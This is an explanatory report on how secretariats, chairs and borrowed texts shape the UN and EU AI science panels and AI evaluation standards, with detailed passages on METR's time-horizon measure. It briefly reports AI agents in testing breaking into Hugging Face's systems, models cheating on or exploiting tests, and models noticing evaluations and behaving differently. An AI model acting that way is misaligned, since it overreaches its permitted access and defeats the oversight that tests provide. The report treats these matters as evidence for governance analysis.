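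### Who wrote the July report and chose its topics?

The preliminary report lists 21 people in the secretariat. Nine, including Gill, work for ODET and handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Another three, from the United Nations University, a UN research organisation, gave "editing and drafting support". They answer to the panel on content and to the university on administration. This was meant to protect the panel's independence, and it does keep the staff who work most closely on the text outside ODET's chain of command.

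The other nine are rapporteurs from UNESCO, the ITU, and the UN's human rights office, industrial development organisation and peacekeeping department. A rapporteur usually writes up what a group has discussed, and so can help keep a point in the next draft. UNESCO and the ITU, which both run AI programmes, supplied five of the nine. The report doesn't describe what the rapporteurs did, so their effect on it is unknown.

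Members had three months. They met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 online meetings before publishing on 1 July. Such a tight schedule would normally favour members with staff to write for them, and the co-chairs may have had the best access to help. Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded, has reported that several people from its community contributed. The IPCC's co-chairs have a similar advantage through their support units.

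There is some evidence that the panel's members, not staff, chose the topics. The UN's FAQ suggested five topics the panel might cover, including open-source software and human oversight of AI, all taken from the list of themes that governments had written for the Dialogue. The panel instead organised its report into seven domains, ranging from AI science to child safety. Still, governments had said the panel should cover "opportunities, risks and impacts", which is so broad that almost any outline would fit.

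The first thematic brief, in September, is a better case. In July the panel had mentioned planning briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, among others, as issues arose. Instead it began with an incident from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) quotes Bengio, who had warned for years about AI systems that people can't control. He and other members with similar interests probably suggested the topic, although almost any panel would have seen such a prominent event as an obvious choice.

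The staff could have affected the brief's timing more than its content. The panel published it as an advance unedited version as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly, and the press contacts were ODET officials. Oweke points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so a few members who write quickly may have the most influence over them. The brief defines loss of control as people no longer being able to dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. If later texts adopt that definition, its authors will have influenced what counts as evidence of loss of control.

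### Is the panel independent?

A week after the July report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had not shown that it was independent. They asked how members had chosen topics, weighed evidence and settled disagreements. They also noted that the panel had named its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and had not published its members' interests. They said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Dignum had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel.

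They also objected to the secretariat, because ODET has its own policy mandate. They wanted ODET clearly separated from the scientific work, and funding pooled so that nobody could connect one government's money with particular findings.

Their criticism of the panel's priorities is the most relevant to the question of influence. The report puts the most advanced AI systems and catastrophic risks first, and gives less space to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. Tucker and colleagues say these priorities resemble the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. If so, the officials who screened the applicants indirectly affected the report's content, whether or not they meant to. But the panel may simply have thought these risks the most urgent, and that judgement looked reasonable after agents broke into real systems during tests in the following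 months.

The critics were less fair about consensus. They quoted the panel as admitting that "no member endorses every point", but it had written that no member "is expected to" endorse every point, a normal disclaimer for a report with 40 authors. They were right that the panel had documented few disagreements, even though governments had made documenting them part of its job.

The panel's public statements address some of these points. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, and they promise not to take instructions from any government. According to the September press release, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. So governments can't edit the text line by line, as they do at the IPCC. The statements leave open questions about donors and how members reach agreement. Among other bodies, the European Medicines Agency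 publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, WHO discloses interests before meetings, and an IPCC committee reviews them in private.

### A definition of AI that passed from text to text

Old text can influence a new body even if its authors have no seat there. For example, much of the panel's definition of AI comes from the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that also helped to start the IPCC's inventory methods. Salvaggio (2026) compared four versions of the definition in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*.

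| Text | Whose objectives? | Autonomy | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | People design systems to operate with varying levels of it | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Systems vary in it | Adds content |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | People design systems to operate with varying levels of it | The same as 2023 |
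| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Systems vary in it | Adds actions |

In 2023 the OECD defined an AI system as one that infers from its input "how to generate outputs". The EU law uses the same wording, and the UN report uses a slightly shorter version. The panel added that AI systems "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio objects that the people who build AI have gradually disappeared from its definition, which could make it harder to hold them responsible. Salvaggio partly blames Bengio's concern with AI systems that behave in ways their designers don't expect.

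The table only weakly supports the claim about Bengio. The OECD dropped the words "human-defined" in November 2023, nearly two years before the panel existed. There was also a technical reason to drop them, since a system that learns from data can pursue goals that nobody wrote down. The panel's definition has no legal force, unlike the EU's, which determines which products the law covers. Elsewhere in the report, the panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. Still, the panel clearly borrowed from the OECD, so whoever drafted the OECD's revision shaped a sentence in a UN report by 40 people who, judging by the wording, mostly started from that revision.

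More than 50 experts worked with staff on the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which member governments then adopted. Staff draft most of the OECD's studies, and committees of government officials clear them for publication. The OECD can also supply measures, because it has far more economists and statisticians than a body like ODET. The UN panel cites at least four OECD products, including a new index of AI policy and a monitor that collects reports of harm from AI.

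Business groups encouraged this reliance. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked for the panel to collate information from the OECD and national AI safety institutes instead of doing new research. The final resolution confines the panel to existing research, but the zero draft had already described the annual report as a synthesis, so ICC's request may have made little difference. Few developing countries belong to the OECD. When the UN panel uses OECD figures, it relies on data that most developing countries had no vote in designing, although they could vote on the panel's members.

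### One chair for two reports

The International AI Safety Report began at a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. The British government chose Bengio to chair it, and he chooses the writers and has final responsibility for the text. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate advisers who comment on drafts but can't veto any of the text. The UK government (2024) gave a contact address in its science and technology ministry for the report's secretariat, so the secretariat is a host-funded unit much like the IPCC's.

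The arrangement is quick, and no government can weaken the findings. But nobody elects the chair, and a chair other than Bengio might have chosen different writers and emphasised other risks. Bengio invited people who disagree with him, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The UN panel cites the 2026 edition of the safety report and shares its chair. A central idea in both documents is that governments may have to act before there is good evidence, because waiting for it could be too late. The safety report called this the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025, and the UN report uses the same phrase. A conclusion that appears in both should therefore not be counted as two independent judgements, although the UN's 40 members, who come from many more countries, may have examined the idea and agreed with it.

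### China's proposal

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. China said at the time that the organisation would coordinate AI rules and help developing countries gain access to the technology.

A country that starts and hosts an organisation usually provides the building, the early money and many of the first staff, who write the first work programme and approach the first experts. China would therefore probably have the most influence over a body it hosts in the early years, as Switzerland did over the ITU's Berne office until 1947. States that join such a body could take control sooner by insisting on electing its head, paying into a common budget and giving no nationality most of the posts.

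### The EU panel, where staff must agree to the rules

The EU has its own scientific panel on AI, but it serves a different purpose. The EU is supranational, meaning that member governments have given it power to make laws that bind companies directly. Its executive, the European Commission, enforces the AI Act on the companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission is the panel's main client and also provides its secretariat, with staff from its research service and from the AI Office, which does the enforcement.

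The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives these officials formal powers that secretariats elsewhere lack:

- The Commission appoints the experts, up to 60 of them, and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation.
- For each task, it chooses a lead expert and two others after consulting the chair.
- The panel adopts its rules of procedure by majority, but only on a proposal from the secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement.

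The last of these makes the secretariat almost exactly the agenda setter the model describes, because members can refuse a draft but can't replace it with their own. The regulation limits how much this matters. It already settles many questions, and it lets a majority of members (31 in a full panel) send the AI Office a formal warning without the Commission's permission if they think a model poses a serious risk. To get information from a company, however, the lead expert needs the support of a third of the members (20 in a full panel), and the AI Office can still refuse the request.

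Members of the EU panel can't work for a company that provides AI models, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The UN panel admits company employees and doesn't publish declarations. The EU panel is more independent of companies than the UN panel, but less independent of officials.

The EU panel may matter more than the UN's for evaluation standards. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), its work includes advising on how to evaluate models, and the AI Office can use that advice in enforcement. The AI Office's staff would have influence because they work for a regulator with legal powers, so we can infer little from this about what staff can do at the UN.

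### Other designs and what they would cost

Before governments settled the UN panel's design, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested giving states a larger role. An advisory council of 40 states would approve a slate of experts proposed by the Secretary-General. The experts, with no direct ties to industry or government, would form a committee of 15 to 20, supported by four working groups of the same size. The council could record dissent in footnotes to the annual report, and could change the report's wording if two-thirds agreed to each change.

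That threshold is a compromise. At the IPCC, one determined government can hold up a sentence. On this council, 27 states would have to agree to change a sentence, and 14 could block the change. Governments would probably take more notice of a report they had helped to approve. But a large enough bloc could rewrite findings it disliked, and an annual report leaves little time for amendments.

The plan would also need more staff. It involves between 75 and 100 experts instead of 40, and each working group would report twice a year, making eight reports a year in addition to the annual one. Part-time experts could not write all of these without much help. The plan is meant to balance scientists and governments, but it might leave more of the drafting to the secretariat.

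CCIA (2025), an American trade association for technology companies, preferred a model closer to the IPCC's, with a plenary at least once a year where governments and observer organisations could nominate experts for working groups. UN officials would then no longer make the first selection of candidates. But companies attend Codex meetings as observers through trade associations like CCIA, and nominations would give them a similar route into the panel. Smaller governments that nominate few IPCC authors would probably nominate few AI experts too, whereas the UN's open call let people apply without their government's help.

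The Umeå researchers' proposals would change less. Publishing members' interests and the size of each donation costs almost nothing, though some experts might decline to serve. Pooled funding is harder, since donors often want credit for a particular project and may give less without it. Moving the secretariat out of ODET would separate it from one policy office, but any other UN host, such as the ITU or UNESCO, also has its own AI programme to promote. The panel could instead employ a few staff who answer only to its co-chairs, extending the arrangement with the United Nations University. That would shift influence from officials to the co-chairs, who would still need outside funding.

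Governments can take up any of these ideas when they review the panel in September 2027. By then ODET will have coordinated the panel for about a year and a half, and it may be the only office with a working plan for the next report.

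## Where do the tests in AI evaluation standards come from?

The UN and EU panels on AI rely mostly on tests made by others. Companies, universities and a few private evaluators build most of the tests. Government institutes, mainly in Britain, Singapore and the United States, try out some of these tests and write guidance for other testers. The committees that write formal standards deal mostly with how to test a system and record the result, and leave the choice of test to the tester. Permanent staff therefore have little say over the tests themselves, although some help choose the draft that everyone else starts from.

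| Stage | Who does the secretarial work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| A company or evaluator builds a test | Its own staff | The company, or donors |
| Government institutes try it | The institutes that lead the exercise | Each institute's government |
| A network of institutes issues guidance | Britain's institute, as coordinator for 2026 | Each member, for its own staff |
| A global committee writes a standard | ANSI, the American member of ISO | ANSI and the experts' employers |
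| A European committee writes a standard for EU law | Danish Standards, Denmark's standards body | Danish Standards and the experts' employers, with some EU money |
| A law or a UN report relies on the result | The European Commission's AI Office, or UN officials | The EU budget, or donors |

Few tests go through every stage. The best-known measure of AI progress came from a private evaluator and appeared in a UN report without any standards committee adopting it.

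### How METR measures a time horizon

METR is a non-profit research group in California that depends on donations and studies whether AI systems could become dangerous. Beth Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, founded it. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person needs for it. The model usually works several times faster.

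*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's calculation. METR uses more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can check. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each one. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate. The model then tries each task six times, and staff check the runs for cheating.

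METR next fits a curve that predicts success from task length. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^s)

Here *s* sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 2 hours and an *s* of 1 should complete 80 per cent of 30-minute tasks, 50 per cent of 2-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 8-hour tasks. A regulator who wanted 80 per cent reliability would therefore give this model a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 2 hours.

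The curve also doesn't show differences between tasks of the same length. METR gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The doubling time comes from comparing models released at different dates:

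doubling time = months between releases ÷ log₂(newer horizon ÷ older horizon)

According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. That implies a doubling time of two months. But the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if the 5 hours were exact, the doubling time could be anything from three weeks to two and a half years. METR gets a much steadier figure by fitting a line to data from many models.

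Outsiders have been able to check this because METR publishes its code and results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon might be 4 hours or 23. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

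However, a steady doubling time doesn't mean that ability is improving steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

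### The tasks ran out

Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR added longer ones, but by early March Cotra, who works there, called even the larger set nearly saturated, meaning the best models solved almost everything in it. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

When few unsolved tasks remain, small choices by the analyst matter more. METR found a mistake in how it fitted the curve, and correcting it cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent but changed earlier ones less (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). If a law had set a limit of, say, 10 hours, that correction could have changed a model's legal status.

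In November 2026 METR published results from a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

METR had also added work that is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So people still design the useful tests, and the measure with the longest record covers the kind of work that AI does best.

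### Companies control the models

An evaluator can test a public model by paying for access like any other customer, but it needs a company's permission to study an unreleased model or what happens inside the company.

In October 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company let METR see confidential evidence but kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, but the removals mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

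Some companies also pay for tests. In late 2024 Epoch AI, another research group, published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The public learned only later that OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch withheld some problems to check for cheating. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's money changed the problems, but rival companies had reason to complain, because seeing the questions in advance can help a developer even if it never trains on them.

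The main AI companies have promised to give outside evaluators more access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful. The Anthropic case suggests that one condition is for companies and evaluators to agree before the work starts on what the evaluator may publish.

### Governments try the tests together

Nine countries and the EU test models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most members are represented by a national AI safety institute, a government body that studies and tests AI systems.

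The United States launched the Network in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement and looked likely to join, but in September the American government announced that Kenya would be the last member for now, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. The Network seems to have no permanent staff of its own, and one member acts as coordinator. Britain took over that role in December 2025, when the members also dropped "safety" from the Network's name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science and technology ministry, had already coordinated the first version of the International AI Safety Report in 2024, by its own account at the time.

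Members have published three joint tests. American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first, a pilot, in November 2024 on a model from Meta. They didn't need Meta's permission because anyone could download the model. The second, in February 2025, covered harmful answers in ten languages, as well as cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software.

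*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) codes what each institute did, based on the published reports. In every exercise, the institutes that led it also ran the models and built the analysis tools. For the language test, Singapore ran all ten languages on its own platform, wrote the instructions for the people marking the answers and led the analysis. Members had discussed which harms to look for, but Singapore turned those categories into something testers could use.

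Kenya's staff marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili in that exercise. In the third they did more, building new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Kenya has no documented model runs in either exercise, and others designed the system used to score its tasks. Canada has no documented runs either, so a country's income doesn't fully explain how the work is divided. Adan and colleagues point out that the records can't show whether either institute wanted a bigger role.

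The agent test had two parts. The test's report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), says that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also names Japan as a leader and lists five outside research groups that helped Australia, including a national science agency's data unit and private security firms. So the smaller institutes also rely on outside experts.

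In the fraud and leaks part, two models acted as agents in nine languages and two others judged what they did. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If an agent behaved unsafely in 30 of 100 runs in each language, and the judge caught 27 of the cases in English but only 20 in Kiswahili, the agent would look safer in Kiswahili only because the judge missed more cases. People checked the judges' work afterwards, but they could see the judges' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

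The exercise could not approve or ban anything, and its main aim was to improve testing methods. This makes the division of labour more important, because if members later adopt a method from these exercises, most will be adopting one that two or three institutes built.

### What the July 2026 guidance contains

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement from discussions that the American institute hosted in San Diego in December 2025. Members agreed, among other things, that evaluators should say what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check the results for errors and take account of different languages and cultures. They didn't agree on how flexible a reporting template should be, or on how much testers should publish if their methods could help someone misuse a model.

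Britain agreed to turn this into detailed guidance, which the Network finished in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for private evaluators who use existing tests and have software, often another AI model, mark the answers. It covers how to choose a test, set it up, run it and look for faults. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists what the guidance leaves out, including building new tests, interpreting results, testing agents and measuring how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. Governments probably need agreed methods most in these areas, but the methods there are also the least settled.

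Evaluators can often raise a model's score by rewording the instructions, so the guidance tells them to tune the instructions on some questions and report the score on others. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 questions for early experiments, 70 to 80 per cent of the total for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

The laboratories with 50 flawed programs from the beginning of this report would keep about 12 of them for the final score. If the model exploited 4 of those, its score would be 33 per cent, but with so few programs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 65 per cent. The guidance says that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

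The two laboratories could both follow the guidance and get different results, because evaluators should choose a number of attempts that suits their purpose and record that number. A reader could see from the records why one laboratory reported 20 per cent and the other 60, but a regulator who needed a single figure would still have to choose between them.

The guidance doesn't name its drafters. Britain probably led the writing, as it had said it would, but the American influence on the content is easier to trace. The text refers readers about ten times to NIST AI 800-2, a draft on the same subject from NIST, the US standards agency, and says it builds on that draft. NIST houses the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the points of agreement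 reflect much of the centre's work. It adds that the centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and wants practices that reflect American values.

Here an existing text clearly became the default for a new one, though the other members accepted it and much of it is ordinary good practice that any competent group might have written. The guidance also recommends two testing tools, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from a Singaporean foundation. Evaluators who use these tools will also adopt their developers' many small choices about how to ask questions and count answers, much as small ministries adopt the IPCC's choices when they use its inventory software.

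Members wrote companion papers separately. Singapore's covers testing whole products rather than models alone, Canada's covers what evaluators should publish, and France's covers what to do first when time and money are short. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network will work on testing agents next.

### SC 42 and the global standards

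The Network's guidance has no formal status. Formal global standards on AI come from SC 42, a committee that ISO and the IEC set up jointly in 2017. As in other IEC committees, a national body supplies the secretariat. For SC 42 that body is ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, a private organisation whose members include companies, government agencies and trade associations.

ISO requires a secretariat to set aside its national point of view. As the committee's secretariat, ANSI arranges meetings, circulates drafts and runs ballots, while a project editor, usually a volunteer paid by their employer, writes each text. The committee's first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for the Chinese company Huawei when he took the post, and its first meeting was in Beijing. So ANSI's role has not given the United States control of the committee, although it does give ANSI early knowledge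 of what everyone is proposing.

SC 42 had published several documents on evaluation by the end of 2025, and others were in draft.

| Document | Subject | Status at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring how well a system sorts things into classes | Published in 2022, revision in draft |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Using mathematical proof to check that a neural network is robust | Published in 2023 |
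| ISO/IEC 25059 | The qualities to look for in an AI system | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | How to evaluate those qualities | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | An overview of testing AI systems | Published in 2025 |
| Later parts of ISO/IEC 42119 | Deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and tests of systems that generate text | In draft |

These documents are voluntary, and most define measures or procedures rather than supplying test questions. To see why the choice of measure matters, suppose a company uses AI to pick candidates for interview, and 100 of its 1,000 applicants are strong. The system picks 120 people, 80 of them strong, so it is right about 940 applicants and its accuracy is 94 per cent. A system that rejected everybody would have an accuracy of 90 per cent. But only two-thirds of the system's picks are strong (its precision), and it finds 80 per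 cent of the strong candidates (its recall). A standard that makes companies report precision and recall gives buyers much better information than one that asks only for accuracy.

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages AI, not how its systems perform. Auditors can certify a company against it, and a company could pass with a model that does badly on every safety test, as long as it has sound procedures for finding and dealing with such problems.

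### JTC 21 and EU law

European standards matter more legally. JTC 21, a committee that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC created in 2021, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Danish Standards provides the committee's secretariat. National standards bodies supply the members, and companies, universities and campaign groups send experts.

The European Commission formally requested these standards in 2023, on ten subjects including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They are for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control access to public benefits. Consultants working for the Commission check whether the drafts meet the law's requirements. If the Commission accepts a finished standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with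 the matching parts of the Act. The WTO gives a similar presumption to countries that follow Codex limits.

The presumption can save a company money. A company that makes certain biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces or other physical traits, may assess its own product if it has fully applied these standards. Otherwise it must pay an outside body to do it.

JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025. prEN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the requested standards to reach public comment, in October 2025 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The committee was also preparing drafts on risk management, bias, data quality, accuracy and robustness, and cybersecurity. None of the requested standards was in force when the comment period closed in January 2026. The committee could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, but that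 standard helps an organisation meet its own aims, whereas the Act is meant to protect the people whom a product affects. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready.

Few of the delays had much to do with the secretariat. Experts disagreed about how detailed the standards should be, and many were working on a law that governments were still negotiating. The Danish staff could schedule more meetings but couldn't make the experts agree. The Commission probably had more influence, because it wrote the request for the standards, could reject the result, and could write its own specifications if the committee failed.

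These standards don't cover the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act requires the makers of those models to test them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't name any tests. For now, a code of practice fills the gap. Independent experts drafted it in a process organised by the AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety section requires evaluations to measure what they are meant to measure and to give results that are repeatable and apply outside the laboratory. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

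Private evaluators also advise on how officials apply the law. The European Commission lists Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, co-founder of FAR.AI, among the members of the EU's scientific panel. Both organisations test AI models. Few people understand these tests as well as those who build them, so the Commission would find it hard to leave such experts out. But they may prefer the methods their own organisations use.

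### A threshold that can age

EU law decides which AI models need the strictest testing by how much computation went into training them, rather than by a test. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its maker must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

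The calculation is simple:

operations = number of chips × operations per second for each chip × seconds of training

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 per second, so they reach 10^25 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take about three days.

EU negotiators agreed on this figure in December 2023, when very few models had reached it. Outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. One advantage of the measure is that a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training, while a test of dangerous abilities requires a model to test. Another is that a model can't affect the result by memorising test questions.

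But the threshold measures the computing used to train a model, and the ability that a given amount of computing produces changes over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, which is a cautious assumption, a model that needed 10^25 operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10^23 three years later. The threshold could then be too lax, because a company could match the models that worried legislators while staying far below it. At the same time, it can become too strict, because cheaper chips let a growing number of ordinary models cross it. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025.

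Legislators expected some of this, so the Commission can change the threshold without a new law, although governments and the European Parliament can object. It can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on the model's abilities or number of users. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model isn't dangerous. The scientific panel advises on these decisions. The AI Office's staff can propose the new number themselves, so they have more direct influence over this threshold than Codex officers have over a food limit.

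The 100-year global warming potential stayed in use partly because so many targets and accounts depended on it. Less depends on the 10^25 threshold so far, so it should be easier to change. Companies close to the threshold will still have a strong interest in where it moves.

### From METR's graph to the UN

In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months in the latest part of that period. Its graph of the trend spread quickly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises how people use the graph, reports that the group behind the widely read forecast *AI 2027* called it the best benchmark for predicting very capable AI.

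The International AI Safety Report then cited a study showing a seven-month doubling time for some software tasks, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. In July 2026 the UN panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, gave a doubling time of four to seven months. The ends of that range match METR's recent and long-run trends, so the figure almost certainly comes from METR's work. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story, says the panel applied the figure to AI's "task complexity", which is much broader than the length of software tasks with checkable answers.

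Over two years, task lengths would grow about 11-fold at the slow end of the range, where they double every seven months, and 64-fold at the fast end, where they double every four. Less than five months after the panel published its report, METR's new estimate of 3.6 months fell just outside the range. The panel's next annual report is due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. If task lengths were 10 hours when the July report came out, ten months later they would be about 27 hours at the slow end of the panel's range, 57 at the fast end and 69 at METR's latest rate.

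Tucker and colleagues use the doubling time in their criticism of the panel. The panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues say the panel's own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. They want the panel to explain how it corrects for this reliance.

That is a fair request, but the doubling time is not the best example. METR runs its own tests instead of relying on developers' figures, and outsiders have reanalysed the data and found much the same trend. The evidence is therefore easier to check than the unpublished company studies behind the ractopamine limits. METR does need companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, and many people in the field have worked for both developers and evaluators. These ties could affect which questions METR asks, but it's hard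 to see how they would produce a false trend in public models.

The figure's omissions are a bigger problem. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation, which uses scores on other tests to estimate horizons that METR didn't measure, but real work inside a company is also messier than METR's tasks. Naam's evidence also comes from developers, so a panel that refused their data would lose some of the best reasons for doubting the graph.

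There is no sign that UN staff chose the figure. It was already famous, and Bengio and other members would have known it well. A secretariat could have influenced how the report described it, for example by asking for the words "software tasks" in the summary, but so could any careful member.

### How AI differs from food and climate

JECFA set its safe dose for aspartame in 1981 and saw no reason to change it in 2023. Neither aspartame nor the human body had changed in that time. But AI developers replace their models every few months, so a test that separates good models from bad ones in January may no longer do so by summer because all the new models pass it.

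Publishing an AI test can also spoil it, because developers could train on the questions, perhaps by accident, when they collect text from the internet. A food standard can explain exactly how to measure a toxin without making the test less useful. The Network's guidance suggests keeping questions or answers private. A standards body that normally publishes everything would then need a trusted laboratory to hold them, and whoever ran that laboratory would decide when to replace the questions. The ITU's group on AI for health faced the same problem with its hidden test cases.

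Testing a model differs from testing an apple for pesticides because the model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. The guidance says evaluators should report any signs of this, but notes that a model may notice the test without showing it.

Regulators also have less control over the samples. An inspector who doubts a company's figures for residues in meat can buy some meat and test it. An outside evaluator can test a public AI model too, but the company may change the model the following week, and it may perform differently depending on whose computers run it. Before release, the evaluator can test only what the company provides. Climate scientists have an easier time because they can measure the atmosphere without a company's permission.

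Slow standard-setting is a bigger problem under these conditions. An ISO standard commonly takes about three years. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it will double ten times in that period, and tasks at the end will be about a thousand times as long as those the drafters had in mind. Growth may well slow before then, but even if doubling took seven months, tasks would be about 35 times as long. This helps to explain why committees write about procedures, which stay relevant longer, and leave the choice of test to others.

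Drafters can also gain more when tests expire. In the agenda-setter example, the drafter could not move an existing rule at 6. Suppose models outgrow the tests so far that the rule protects people no better than a rule at 2 once did. The same drafter could then get 8 by majority vote, or 6 by consensus, with 6 restoring the old level of protection. Each time a test expires, members need a replacement quickly, and an organisation that already has one gets another chance to set the terms. Staff who only keep the records gain little, since the old records describe tests that nobody uses any more.
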